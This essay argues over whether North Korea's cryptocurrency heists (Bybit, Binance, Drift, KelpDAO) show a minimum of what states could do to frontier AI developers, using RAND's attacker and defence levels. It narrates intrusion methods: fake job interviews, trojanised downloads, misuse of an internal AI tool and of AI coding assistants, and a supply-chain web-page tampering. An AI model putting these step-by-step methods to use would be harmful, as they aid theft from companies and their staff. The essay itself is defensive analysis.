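# North Korea as a lower bound on what states can do to AI developers

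## North Korea's hacking units and what AI developers have to protect

North Korea is a poor country under heavy international sanctions, and over the past decade its government's hackers have stolen billions of dollars from banks and cryptocurrency companies. In 2025 they took about $1.5 billion from one exchange, Bybit. Some of their victims had spent heavily on security, so people now cite the thefts when debating the security of frontier AI developers, the companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models.

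The lower-bound argument is that if a state as poor as North Korea can do so much to well-funded defenders, then China or Russia, with larger cyber forces and intelligence services, could do at least as much to an AI company. Others see North Korea as a special case. In their view, it does well because it specialises in theft, accepts being caught and has little diplomatic standing to lose, so its results are a poor guide to those of other states. The dispute is partly about capability, meaning what an attacker could achieve against a given target with a specified effort if it tried. It is also partly about willingness, meaning how often and by which methods a state chooses to attack, given the consequences it expects.

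### The bureau and its groups

The security researcher samczsun, in *Demystifying the North Korean Threat*, attributes almost all of North Korea's cyber warfare to one intelligence agency, the Reconnaissance General Bureau, including nearly all the North Korean activity that investigators have seen in the cryptocurrency industry. Sources disagree about whom the agency answers to. Both samczsun and IntelliNews' *South Korean military cyber attacks hit record 19,000 cases in 2025* (2026) put it under the army's General Staff. According to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hacking machine is bigger than Lazarus* (2026), it bypasses the army and reports directly to the country's leader, Kim Jong Un.

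The agency also has a new name, the General Reconnaissance and Information Bureau, according to *Beyond Lazarus*, a September 2026 study by the security firms Sekoia and Kudelski Security. IntelliNews dates the reorganisation to 2025, while IntelFusions dates it to 2026. Most writers still use the old name. Sekoia interprets the frequent reshuffling beneath the top agencies as deliberate, because it keeps them competing for Kim's favour and makes it harder for foreign governments to work out which unit did what.

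Outsiders can't see how the bureau assigns its staff, so investigators group activity by similar tools and targets and name each cluster. Each firm has its own naming scheme, so one group can easily have four or five names. For years the press called nearly all of this activity "Lazarus". Sekoia and Kudelski now divide Lazarus into six clusters, which IntelFusions lists as TEMP.Hermit, Citrine Sleet, CryptoCore, Jade Sleet, Moonstone Sleet and Famous Chollima.

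Jade Sleet, better known by the FBI's name TraderTraitor, carried out the Bybit theft. Some firms track it as UNC4899. samczsun considers it the most sophisticated North Korean group attacking the cryptocurrency industry, and notes that it almost exclusively targets exchanges and other companies with large reserves. It usually gains access through a person. Before the theft from the online game Axie Infinity, its hackers approached a senior engineer on LinkedIn, interviewed the engineer several times for a job and then sent a fake offer containing malware.

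UNC1069, also called Sapphire Sleet or MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, is a separate group that also targets cryptocurrency. Investigators link it to the March 2026 compromise of Axios, a widely used software package. Google has since described several break-ins by the group at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. The hackers exploited AI coding assistants to distribute their malware in these break-ins, according to *North Korean hackers using AI coding assistant to spread malware* (Reddy, 2026).

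Kimsuky and Andariel mainly spy. Kimsuky collects political and diplomatic intelligence, largely by phishing officials and Korea specialists, and is big enough that Sekoia and Kudelski treat it as a "mega cluster" with several branches. Andariel targets military and technical secrets. It also runs ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. IntelFusions lists two strains of Andariel's own, Maui and H0lyGh0st, and a rented Russian service that Andariel used in 2024.

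This split between spying and earning took shape between 2018 and 2023, as the number of operators grew. The split is loose, since Sekoia finds that nearly all of the six clusters make money, some as their main job and some to pay for espionage. Theft for money does have an unusual place in North Korea's programme, as the special-case view holds, but the country also keeps people whose daily work is stealing documents and designs, and they might well be the ones to raid an AI company.

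### The IT workers

Besides its hackers, North Korea has thousands of people working remotely for foreign companies under false identities. samczsun traces most of them to a different body, the Munitions Industry Department, which is responsible for the nuclear missile programme.

A North Korean applicant uses stolen or forged identity documents and hides behind proxies and virtual private networks. The employer ships a work laptop to an accomplice in the country where the applicant claims to live. The accomplice keeps it running alongside others in a "laptop farm", and the worker operates it from abroad, sometimes through a small device that relays the screen and keyboard over the internet. Many of these workers simply do the job and send the wages home. One cluster applied to more than 1,100 companies between late 2024 and early 2025, according to The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud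 Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026).

The scheme has managers and quotas. In October 2026, the US Treasury sanctioned several people, including the head of a delegation in Russia who had to make sure that the workers met their earnings targets (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). The Treasury also accuses North Korea's IT operatives of using sensitive data to extort businesses. And samczsun describes workers who stayed inside a company for up to a year before they used their access to break into further systems or take the money. AI developers have most reason to worry about this last pattern, since a remote engineer has inside access from the start.

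### How many people, and how much money

North Korea has several thousand hackers, and the evidence does not support a much more precise estimate. The most recent public count is 8,400, which South Korea's Cyber Operations Command gave to parliament in October 2024, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's 8,400-strong hacking group escalates attacks on S. Korea* (2024). South Korea's Defence Ministry had counted 6,000 in January 2015, double its earlier figure of 3,000, according to a news report titled *South Korea* (2015). Other estimates do not show the same steady growth. Recorded Future (2023), a threat-intelligence company, found figures as low as 1,800 for 2017 and as high as 7,000 for 2019, and warned that an accurate count is difficult because so little information leaves the country. Some of the variation probably comes from definitions, because a count of people who support cyber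 operations will be larger than a count of people who break into networks.

The economy is also hard to measure, because North Korea publishes no national accounts. The usual estimate of its national income comes from South Korea's central bank, the Bank of Korea, and in recent years has been roughly $30 billion a year, less than a fiftieth of South Korea's. The bank has to value North Korean output at South Korean prices, so the true figure could be quite different. By that estimate, the Bybit theft alone was worth about 5 per cent of North Korea's annual national income.

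The one much-repeated estimate of North Korea's spending on hacking is $400 million to $800 million a year, or 10 to 20 per cent of its military budget. It goes back to a 2015 BBC report about a defector's warnings. Because it is old and has a single origin, it deserves little weight except as an order of magnitude.

### What a frontier AI developer holds

Security planners discuss model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained AI model, more than any other asset. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, explains that the weights matter so much because producing them takes far more resources than using them. Producing them requires enormous computing power, large amounts of data and a great deal of research. The report cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini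 Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs the model's architecture, which may be possible to infer from the weights, and enough computing power to run the model, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word).

Whoever holds a copy of a model can run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring, and the developer cannot take the copy back. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

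The large size of model weights helps the defender. RAND assumes that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. At one megabyte per second, copying out one terabyte takes more than eleven days, which gives a security team time to notice. This is why some of RAND's stronger defences physically limit how fast data can leave.

Training code and research results have no such protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), examines the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper. About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, such improvements halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance. Some of the most valuable ideas can be explained in a short conversation, and they are spread across code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories.

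Model weights and training techniques are useful to different thieves. Stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, with no further research. A stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to train models. China has these resources, while North Korea, as far as anyone can tell, does not have them at anything like the necessary scale. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a poorly resourced thief could pass an insight on or sell it to someone better equipped, and North Korea has experience selling stolen goods.

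### RAND's grades of attacker and defence

After interviewing about thirty experts, RAND built a scale for AI companies that gives security people a common way to make statements like "safe against a state". It has five operational capacity levels for attacks, OC1 to OC5, and five security levels for defences, SL1 to SL5. Each security level describes the defences needed to withstand an attacker at the capacity level with the same number.

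| Attack | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Typical cases | Matching defence, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1: commercial security products, multifactor login |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: best practice throughout; weights on servers only |
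| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders | SL3: staff reach weights only through interfaces that resist copying; two independent security layers |
| OC4 | 100, including specialists in human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4: isolated storage, hardware limits on output; four layers |
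| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: a completely isolated network for weights outside production use; eight layers |

The budgets cover only the specific operation. The $10 million for an OC4 attack doesn't include the attacker's "vast infrastructure", as RAND calls it, legal cover from its government or ability to intercept communications. A state that already has these can mount another attack cheaply.

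RAND makes weaker claims about the higher levels of its security scale. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the top-priority operations against it. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve at the time and expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach it.

The scale has changed little since. RAND's June 2024 revision affected the acknowledgements, the formatting and one appendix. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the attacker grades in 2026 with the same staff, time and budget figures. They also split the defence levels into two sets, one for weights and one for research insights, so that a company can aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights. The experts they consulted worried most about human sources, meaning staff who talk too freely and people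 an adversary recruits or plants.

### Where North Korea, China and Russia would fall

RAND grades operations and does not assign a grade to any country in its definitions or main chapters. It comes closest in a list of figures meant to convey the scale of "highly resourced state actors", a phrase it ties to OC5. The list includes North Korea's alleged hacking budget, American spending, and an FBI director's remark about the size of China's hacker workforce, but it does not include Russia.

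We have to estimate North Korea's grade ourselves, using the rough numbers above. A full-sized OC4 operation takes 100 people and costs $10 million. If it did nothing else, North Korea could staff about 84 of these at a time with its 8,400 hackers, and could pay for 40 to 80 a year with $400 million to $800 million. RAND credits the top cyber-capable nations with more than 100 a year. On these figures, North Korea belongs in OC4, somewhat below the top nations.

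North Korea seems unable to carry out an OC5 operation. One such operation could cost more than the country's alleged annual hacking budget, and it requires expertise years ahead of public knowledge. The cryptocurrency thefts show no sign of such expertise. samczsun knows of no case in which North Korea used a zero-day (a software flaw exploited before its maker has a fix) against a cryptocurrency company, although it has used them against other targets.

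On most readings of RAND's definition, China and Russia would count among the "most capable nation-states", which would put their routine operations in OC4 and their few highest-priority operations in OC5.

A country's grade is separate from the grade of a particular theft. No public account gives the number of people who worked on the Bybit operation or its cost. If ten people did it in a few months, it was an OC3 operation regardless of the resources the state behind them could have committed, and it would be evidence of what a modest effort can achieve.

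RAND's experts also scored how feasible each of 38 attack methods would be at each grade. They were told to consider whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the costs and risks, so the scores combine capability with willingness. The special-case view treats these separately, which makes the scores harder to use for settling the argument between the two camps. The experts agreed fairly well about OC1 to OC3 and much less about OC4 and OC5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

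## The argument for a lower bound and the case against it

RAND's experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers, and the history of AI companies can't settle the matter. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. The leaks that RAND counts involved models that Meta and Mistral had already shared with outsiders. Any estimate of how a frontier AI developer would fare against a determined state therefore has to be based on break-ins at other kinds of company. North Korea's thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges are an obvious place to start because they are recent, large and unusually well documented. In October 2026, North Korean hackers took $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance, the largest theft in history according to Uren's *The Ritual Bitcoin Sacrifices Will Continue Until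 Security Improves* (2026).

### The argument in five steps

The lower-bound argument tends to appear in print as a passing remark. Written out in full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. North Korea has repeatedly broken into well-funded companies that were trying to keep it out.
2. China and Russia match or exceed North Korea in every skill and resource that mattered in those break-ins.
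3. Frontier AI developers are no harder to break into than those companies.
4. Against a given target, an attacker with more skill and resources is at least as likely to succeed as an attacker with less.
5. Therefore, China and Russia could do at least as well against frontier AI developers.

The conclusion does follow from the premises, and a little notation shows how. Let P(attacker, target) be the chance that an attacker succeeds against a target with a given amount of effort. Premises 2 and 4 together mean that

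P(China, exchange) ≥ P(North Korea, exchange).

Premise 3 means that

P(China, AI developer) ≥ P(China, exchange).

So P(China, AI developer) is at least as large as P(North Korea, exchange), and the same goes for Russia. Premise 1 is meant to show that this minimum is high enough to worry about.

The lower bound is hard to quantify because public reports cover North Korea's successes much better than its failures. If its hackers succeed in one attempt out of fifty, the argument shows only that China could succeed at least that often. Even that rate would matter to an AI developer, since a state can usually try again.

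The numbered version of the argument is a reconstruction, but some writers have defended parts of it in print. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, states the ranking most plainly. In *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he complains that AI companies can barely keep out amateurs, are even further from "North Korea-proof security", and are nowhere near ready for China's Ministry of State Security at full force. He explains Google DeepMind's scale of security levels in the same terms, saying that a company needs level 3 against "the North Koreas of the world" and level 4 to have any chance against a priority effort by the most capable states.

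*AI Security Priorities* (2026) applies the lower-bound argument to hiring. It cites North Korean operatives who got jobs in the United States, then directly concludes that ordinary background checks may not stop stronger attackers, which it calls "highly capable, state-aligned actors," from getting into AI companies.

Premise 4 is close to an assumption that RAND builds into its scale. Its attacker grades are "monotonic", which means that each grade includes, by definition, everything the grades below it can do. RAND admits that this is a simplification, because the scale combines funding, expertise, staff numbers, infrastructure and existing access to the target. An OC5 operation can do whatever an OC3 operation can, whoever runs it, but the definition doesn't establish that China's hackers have every skill that North Korea's have. That is a factual question, and the argument relies on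 premise 2 to settle it.

### Why a ranking is enough

The lower-bound argument assumes only that China is at least as good as North Korea at the things that made North Korea's attacks succeed. If so, China could carry out the same attacks. The argument doesn't require an estimate of how many zero-days China holds or how much it has already stolen.

Using North Korea as a lower bound is attractive because China's real strength is so hard to estimate. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND warns that counting only detected operations systematically underestimates advanced attacks. In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade and used to work on security at Anthropic, describes a rough check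 that compares the targets listed in leaked US National Security Agency records with public reports of attacks. Most of those targets don't appear in the reports.

North Korea's big thefts, on the other hand, become public almost immediately. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) appeared within a week of the theft, and the bureau blamed North Korea for the Binance theft within days. "DPRK [North Korea] doesn't hide," Taylor Monahan, a security researcher at the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask, told DL News after the Bybit theft. So the argument uses the attacker whose results we can see best to set a minimum for attackers whose results we mostly can't see. Any abilities that China has kept secret would only put it further above that minimum.

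But secrecy makes the ranking harder to check. Comparing China with North Korea requires evidence of what China can do, and the operations it has hidden presumably include failures. People often turn to headcounts. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, and co-author Dan Lahav say in *The AI Security Landscape* that interviewees from the intelligence community put China's state-employed attackers at over 100,000, roughly twelve times South Korea's count of North Korean hackers. A larger staff makes it more likely that China has people with any given skill, but doesn't prove it.

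The case that states threaten AI developers can also be made without North Korea. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* argues from China's own record that it has both the motive and the means to steal unreleased models. Ladish also relies on Chinese operations, including the theft of designs for the F-35 fighter and of 22 million US government personnel records. Readers who find these cases convincing have little need for the lower-bound argument. It is more useful for persuading someone who thinks they were exceptional efforts by a very large state, because North Korea is small and poor and keeps succeeding.

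### Specialisation

Most people would agree that China and Russia are stronger cyber powers than North Korea overall, but Premise 2 requires them to be at least as good at each thing that mattered. The special-case view holds that they may not be.

A large teaching hospital has more surgeons, more money and better equipment than a small clinic that only does cataract operations, so almost any overall ranking would put the hospital first. But the clinic's surgeons do the same operation many times a day, and a cataract patient may well be safer with them. If we knew only that the clinic had excellent results, we couldn't infer that the hospital's cataract results were at least as good. The hospital could probably catch up by hiring the clinic's surgeons or setting up its own unit, but until it did, the overall ranking would be misleading about cataract operations.

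Several people who follow North Korea describe it as this kind of specialist. The cryptographer Kostas Chalkias told ForkLog that the country's strengths are phishing, deepfakes and deception. No other government depends so heavily on robbing companies. Recorded Future's *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI*, a commentary from April 2026, goes further and calls North Korea the one state whose entire foreign-currency revenue comes from cyber theft. That overstates the case, because the country also earns wages from its remote IT workers. North Korea's hackers get constant practice, and they can quickly tell from the money they steal whether a method worked.

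Neither Chalkias nor Recorded Future argues that China or Russia would do worse against the same targets, so the step from "North Korea specialises" to "premise 2 is false" is a reconstruction too. Specialisation also helps AI developers only if an attack on them would need what North Korea specialises in.

To rob an exchange, hackers have to get into the company, reach the people and systems that control the money, trigger a transfer and launder the proceeds. If China is worse at laundering cryptocurrency, it is a worse bank robber but no worse at stealing model weights. A defender of the lower bound can therefore narrow premise 2 to the skills that matter against an AI developer, such as tricking engineers and moving from one compromised account to another. The comparison then runs through North Korea's chances against an AI developer:

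P(China, AI developer) ≥ P(North Korea, AI developer) ≥ P(North Korea, exchange).

The narrower premise is easier to defend, but it makes premise 3 harder to defend. North Korea's knowledge of cryptocurrency would be no use at an AI company, so premise 3 would require its hackers to do as well there without it. If Chalkias is right that North Korea is best at deception, narrowing the premise also doesn't remove the objection, because a raid on an AI developer could easily begin with a deceived employee.

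### A different kind of target

A cryptocurrency exchange has to send assets out as part of its business, so it needs a way to authorise large transfers, and a thief who takes over that process can have the money in minutes. An AI developer has little reason to send a full copy of its model weights anywhere except to data centres that it or its partners control, and the large size of the files also gives some protection. If North Korea's record is mainly evidence about payment systems, it may be a poor guide to what states can do to AI developers.

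The difference could also favour the attacker. Exchanges lose money immediately when they are robbed, so they have had reason for years to improve their security. An AI developer may never find out that its research has leaked, and many more people there need daily access to the valuable material. Premise 3 is about how hard the two kinds of company are to rob, and AI developers could be less familiar targets without being any harder to rob.

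The argument depends heavily on what the attacker wants. "Doing at least as well" against an AI developer could mean using an unreleased model, reading research documents or copying the weights, and premise 3 might well be true for the documents and false for the weights. In April 2026 Recorded Future described how a group gained access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model under restricted release, on the day of its announcement. Someone in the group worked for an outside contractor, and the group guessed the model's web address from the names of earlier models. This let them use the model, which is much less than having its weights.

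### From "could" to "will"

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion is about capability, not willingness. We can't infer from it how often China or Russia would attack an AI developer, or whether they would accept the methods that North Korea uses.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, list several things that hold states back. A government caught hacking American companies faces diplomatic consequences and possible retaliation. It also has limited resources and may not want to use scarce zero-days on lower-priority targets. Ladish explains that each use of a zero-day gives defenders a chance to spot and fix the flaw, and a replacement can cost millions of dollars.

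Banerjee and Aarne discuss tampering with AI models, which they think states are more likely to do than other attackers, but they write about states in general. On the special-case view, the restraints they describe are much weaker for North Korea. It is already under heavy sanctions, has little trade with the victims' countries to lose, and doesn't seem to mind when the FBI names it as the attacker. China and Russia have more to lose, so they might attack less often or rule out methods that would quickly expose them. In that case, North Korea's record would overstate what China and Russia will do.

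A theft of model weights need not be as visible, however, because copying a file leaves the original in place, whereas an exchange notices that its coins are gone. Dave Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state would face diplomatic consequences if it openly released a stolen American model. The developer could train its model in advance to respond to a secret phrase, then use the phrase to identify a stolen copy. A state that kept the model for its own use would avoid most of that risk. China could therefore be much more cautious than North Korea and still think the theft worthwhile.

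Motives also differ, which tends to favour the lower-bound side. Banerjee guesses that another country might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights, but doubts that they are worth much if freely downloadable models are only a few months behind. For a government that needs cash, an exchange holding billions is a better target. The Cipher Brief points out that China could use a stolen model in its military and in its own AI research. If North Korea has never tried to steal a frontier model, that may just be because robbing exchanges pays better.

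A cautious state might also hold back because it expects few opportunities. Banerjee suggests that a thief may get only "one chance" at a frontier model, since AI companies would tighten their security after a known theft, though he says he wouldn't be surprised if thieves got many chances. North Korea can target another exchange when one tightens its security, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers.

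### The intermediate position

One can accept all five steps without adding a sixth, "so China and Russia will do it". On this intermediate position, North Korea's record sets a minimum for what stronger states could do to AI developers, but not for the probability that they try. The position differs from the lower-bound argument only in making that limit explicit, and someone who holds it must still defend premises 2 and 3.

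Ladish comes closest to this view in print, saying in the 2024 talk that advanced states can compromise almost any target, but at a cost that forces them to choose carefully. SL4 defences might be enough for a company that is only number 400 on the list of those China wants to hack, but one near the top would need SL5. RAND similarly observes that even the most advanced states rarely carry out their most highly resourced operations.

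Aschenbrenner similarly separates capability from willingness. A security expert told him that China could probably steal the weights of a human-level AI system, even after a crash programme of private security. This is a claim about capability because it assumes that China makes the theft its top priority. Aschenbrenner was more reassuring about willingness, writing in 2024 that China's leaders probably hadn't yet grasped how important AI would become and so weren't yet making their most extreme efforts.

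Neither author expected that to last. Both thought the leading AI companies would become top targets as their models grew more valuable. They may be right, but that forecast needs evidence about what China and Russia want, which North Korea's thefts don't provide.

The lack of confirmed weight thefts shows why the distinction between capability and willingness matters. States may have tried and failed, which would be evidence against their capability. They may have made little or no attempt, in which case the lack of thefts is evidence about their willingness, and the defences remain untested. They may also have succeeded without anyone noticing, which Ladish expected had already happened by 2024. People who build numerical models of cyber risk keep capability and willingness apart for this reason. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), for example,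 treats the number of attempts in a year separately from the chance that an attempt succeeds.

How often a state attacks and how likely it is to succeed are not completely independent. Hackers improve with practice, so a state that often robs companies will probably get better at it. A government that insists on staying hidden also has to give up some methods that work, so its chance of success may be well below what it could achieve if it stopped caring about exposure. This is probably the best argument for the special-case view, because it implies that North Korea's tolerance for exposure may be part of the reason its attacks succeed, as well as a reason it makes so many.

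An AI developer planning its defences has a reason to give a state's capability more weight than its present willingness to attack. A government can change its priorities in weeks, while Ladish, citing RAND, says the research needed for SL5 could take five years. A company that waited for signs of a serious Chinese effort would start much too late. But preparing for everything a state could do is expensive. Ladish guesses that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and a company that spent that much would fall behind rivals that didn't. The likelihood of an attack therefore still matters.

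### What the evidence has to decide

The two sides disagree about a handful of factual questions:

- Were North Korea's victims well defended in the places where it attacked them? A company can spend a great deal on security and still let one compromised laptop approve a huge transfer. Premise 1 needs defences that were good where it counted.
- Are China and Russia at least as good as North Korea at deceiving employees and at moving through a company once inside? Budgets and headcounts can't answer this, but their past break-ins at well-defended companies might.
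- Would the methods that work against an exchange also get terabytes of weights, or a few pages of research, out of an AI developer?
- How much would North Korea's results suffer if its hackers had to avoid being identified? If the answer is "not much", more cautious states could copy its methods.
- Are AI tools changing the order of the states? A ranking based on human skill may not last if attackers can get much of that skill from a model.
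- How many fewer attempts would China and Russia make, and would each one be enough better to make up for it?

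## How strong were the defenders that North Korea beat?

The lower-bound argument starts from the claim that North Korea has repeatedly broken into well-funded companies that were trying to keep it out. The best test of that claim is the theft of 29 October 2026 from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance was rich and knew that North Korean hackers were targeting it, and five days after the theft it published a fairly detailed account of how they got in.

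### The Binance theft

Most of what is publicly known comes from that account, so it is the victim's version of events. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) contains the fullest summary of the account.

The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that ran Binance's wallets went looking for Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Apple computers. He clicked on a search advertisement and downloaded a copy that hackers had tampered with. Binance spotted the infection, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. That was a competent response, and many companies would then have considered the incident over. But the hackers had already learned the engineer's role and who his colleagues were.

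In September the hackers targeted a second software engineer, who was looking for a new job and whose profile on a recruitment platform showed that he worked at Binance. According to Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, a "project director" at a company that did not exist contacted him, and he went through several rounds of interviews, including a video call with the supposed chief executive. One interviewer, posing as a recruiter, shared a social media account full of personal photos and videos to win his trust. Near the end of another interview, the hackers told him to download a coding assignment, which he did on his work computer. When he set the project up, hidden code replaced part of a legitimate development tool with a malicious version that took commands from the hackers' server.

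Binance calls this "zero-day malware", meaning malware too new for the computer's security software to recognise. At this stage the hackers didn't need a zero-day in the usual sense, a previously unknown software flaw, because the engineer ran their code himself.

On 20 October they used his computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet developers. One was the engineer from June. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the old controls let one employee's account reach other employees' machines. (Security experts have warned that groups like this may also be using AI of their own.)

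The hackers' most valuable find was a token on the June engineer's laptop that let its holder deploy containers. A container is a packaged program that a company runs on its servers. With this token, the hackers could run their own program close to the service that signs payments from Binance's wallets.

On 29 October they logged in to the other wallet developer's computer, used the stolen credentials to deploy a container and ran a script against the signing service. They didn't need the wallets' private keys, the secret numbers that authorise transfers. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, posted within hours, reported no evidence that any key had leaked. According to Donnelly (2026), *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened*, Binance's own systems signed every transaction the attackers wrote.

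The transfers began at 20:05 UTC. By 20:09, five wallets had sent 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, to an address the hackers controlled. Bitcoin and other currencies followed, and most of the money was gone in about twenty minutes, according to Security Buzz's *The Biggest Crypto Heist Ever Didn't Need a Single Stolen Key* (2026).

An internal alert about large transfers reached Binance's staff, who suspended withdrawals, but the theft continued. The last unauthorised transfer went out at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). The hackers had used 50 signing transactions to change what the wallets would permit, and Binance had to invent a procedure for revoking those permissions while the money was leaving. Donnelly points to a change Ethereum made in May 2025 that lets a simple wallet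 authorise a batch of payments with one signature, where previously each payment needed its own. Such a permission can stay in force until the owner cancels it, which would explain why halting ordinary withdrawals wasn't enough.

Binance put the loss at about $6.3 billion. By 3 November, Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45 per cent, which left the thieves with roughly $3.4 billion. Binance promised to cover every customer's loss. By 26 November, it had restored withdrawals on all but a few networks, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (2026).

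The FBI blamed North Korea two days after the Binance theft, in an alert that held the country "responsible for the theft of more than $6 billion" (Radcliffe, *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*). The FBI named TraderTraitor, the group it also holds responsible for the Bybit theft (ABC News, *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack*, 2026). Several cryptocurrency experts had already said the theft looked like North Korean work. The FBI, the US Secret Service and the US tax authority's investigators then asked the industry to block the laundering, which by that point involved thousands of seemingly automated transactions (Greig, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). North Korea denies the accusation, as it denied carrying out the 2014 attack on Sony.

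### What Binance had in place

Binance was clearly well funded. It could promise to repay billions of dollars from an emergency fund and its own money, and it already held enough of the stolen currencies to replace 90 per cent of what was missing. We don't know from this how much it spent on security, but lack of money can't have limited its security.

It was also trying to defend itself. The engineer who fell for the fake interview had security software on his work computer, though it missed the malware. Binance says it detected and stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026, and only a limited number of engineers had direct access to the wallets. In the June episode, the security team found an infection on one engineer's laptop and dealt with it.

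The repairs after the theft show more about which defences mattered. Binance rebuilt the wallet system and the AI tool, cancelled engineers' credentials and tokens, scanned employees' devices more thoroughly and tightened the risk controls on the wallet service. Tyler Reguly, a security researcher at the software company Fortra, told Muncaster that employees will always interview for other jobs on company time, so employers need to control what a work laptop can download and run, and what its user is allowed to do. He also conceded that developers' laptops are among the hardest devices to lock down without disrupting work.

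An exchange's customers expect their money quickly, so it keeps some funds in "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet and pay out without human approval. This makes them harder to protect. Donnelly counts 18.9 million outgoing transactions from one Binance wallet, too many to check by hand. But Binance could have required a second engineer to approve any new program that could reach the signing service, and put a separate automatic limit on how much the wallets would pay out in a few minutes.

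RAND designed its security levels for model weights, but they also give a rough idea of how good Binance's defenses were. SL3 calls for two independent layers of security. At Binance, one engineer's token and another's computer were enough to run code whose requests the signing service accepted, and there was apparently no second layer. On this attack path, Binance looks closer to SL2 than to SL3.

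SL2 is only meant to stop a lone hacker. The group that robbed Binance spent five months on the operation and maintained a fictitious company with several fake employees, so it was probably working at OC3 or above. On RAND's scale, an attacker at that level should beat SL2 defenses. The theft is therefore good evidence that a rich, alert company can leave a weak path to its most valuable asset, and that North Korea can find it. It is much weaker evidence of how North Korea would do against a company that had reached SL3.

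### Bybit, Drift and KelpDAO

Bybit's defences looked stronger on paper. In February 2025 it was the second-largest cryptocurrency exchange in the world, and it kept much of its ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in a cold wallet, whose keys stayed offline. Several people had to approve each transfer on separate hardware devices, so stealing one person's laptop or key would not have been enough to move the ether.

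TraderTraitor went through a supplier instead. Bybit managed the wallet with software from another company, Safe. The hackers got into a Safe developer's computer, used it to reach Safe's cloud storage, and altered the web page that Safe's customers used. The added code acted only when the customer was Bybit. On 21 February, Bybit's staff opened the page to approve what appeared to be a routine transfer between the company's own wallets. The details on the screen looked right, but the instruction they signed gave the hackers control of the wallet. The hackers took about 400,000 ether, worth $1.5 billion. Forensic investigators found no break-in on Bybit's own systems.

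Bybit had more than one layer of defence, but they weren't independent. All the approvers looked at the same web page, and their hardware devices showed the real instruction in a form that was very hard to read. An independent program that decoded each transaction before anyone signed it would probably have caught the fraud. Even so, Bybit supports premise 1 better than Binance does, because its approval process was a serious attempt to guard the money itself and the hackers still got round it.

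The two large thefts of April 2026 were from smaller organisations. Drift, a trading platform on the Solana network, lost about $285 million. Drift said the hackers had spent roughly six months posing as a trading firm. They sent people to meet Drift's contributors at conferences and deposited more than $1 million of their own money to look genuine. They then obtained signatures that gave them administrative control. Drift required only two of five approvals for such a change, and had recently removed the delay that would have given others time to object.

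KelpDAO, which issues tokens backed by ether, lost about $292 million through a bridge, a service that moves tokens between networks. The bridge relied on a single verifier, run by LayerZero, to confirm that a transfer was real. The hackers tampered with some of the servers that supplied the verifier with information and flooded the others with traffic to knock them offline. The verifier then approved a transfer that had never happened. LayerZero blamed TraderTraitor and said that KelpDAO should have used several verifiers. KelpDAO replied that it had used LayerZero's standard settings.

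These thefts add little to the case that North Korea beats strong defenders. They show patience and technical skill, and few companies would expect a hacker to attend their conferences for half a year. But neither victim had anything like Binance's resources, and both had set up their most important control in a way that gave little protection.

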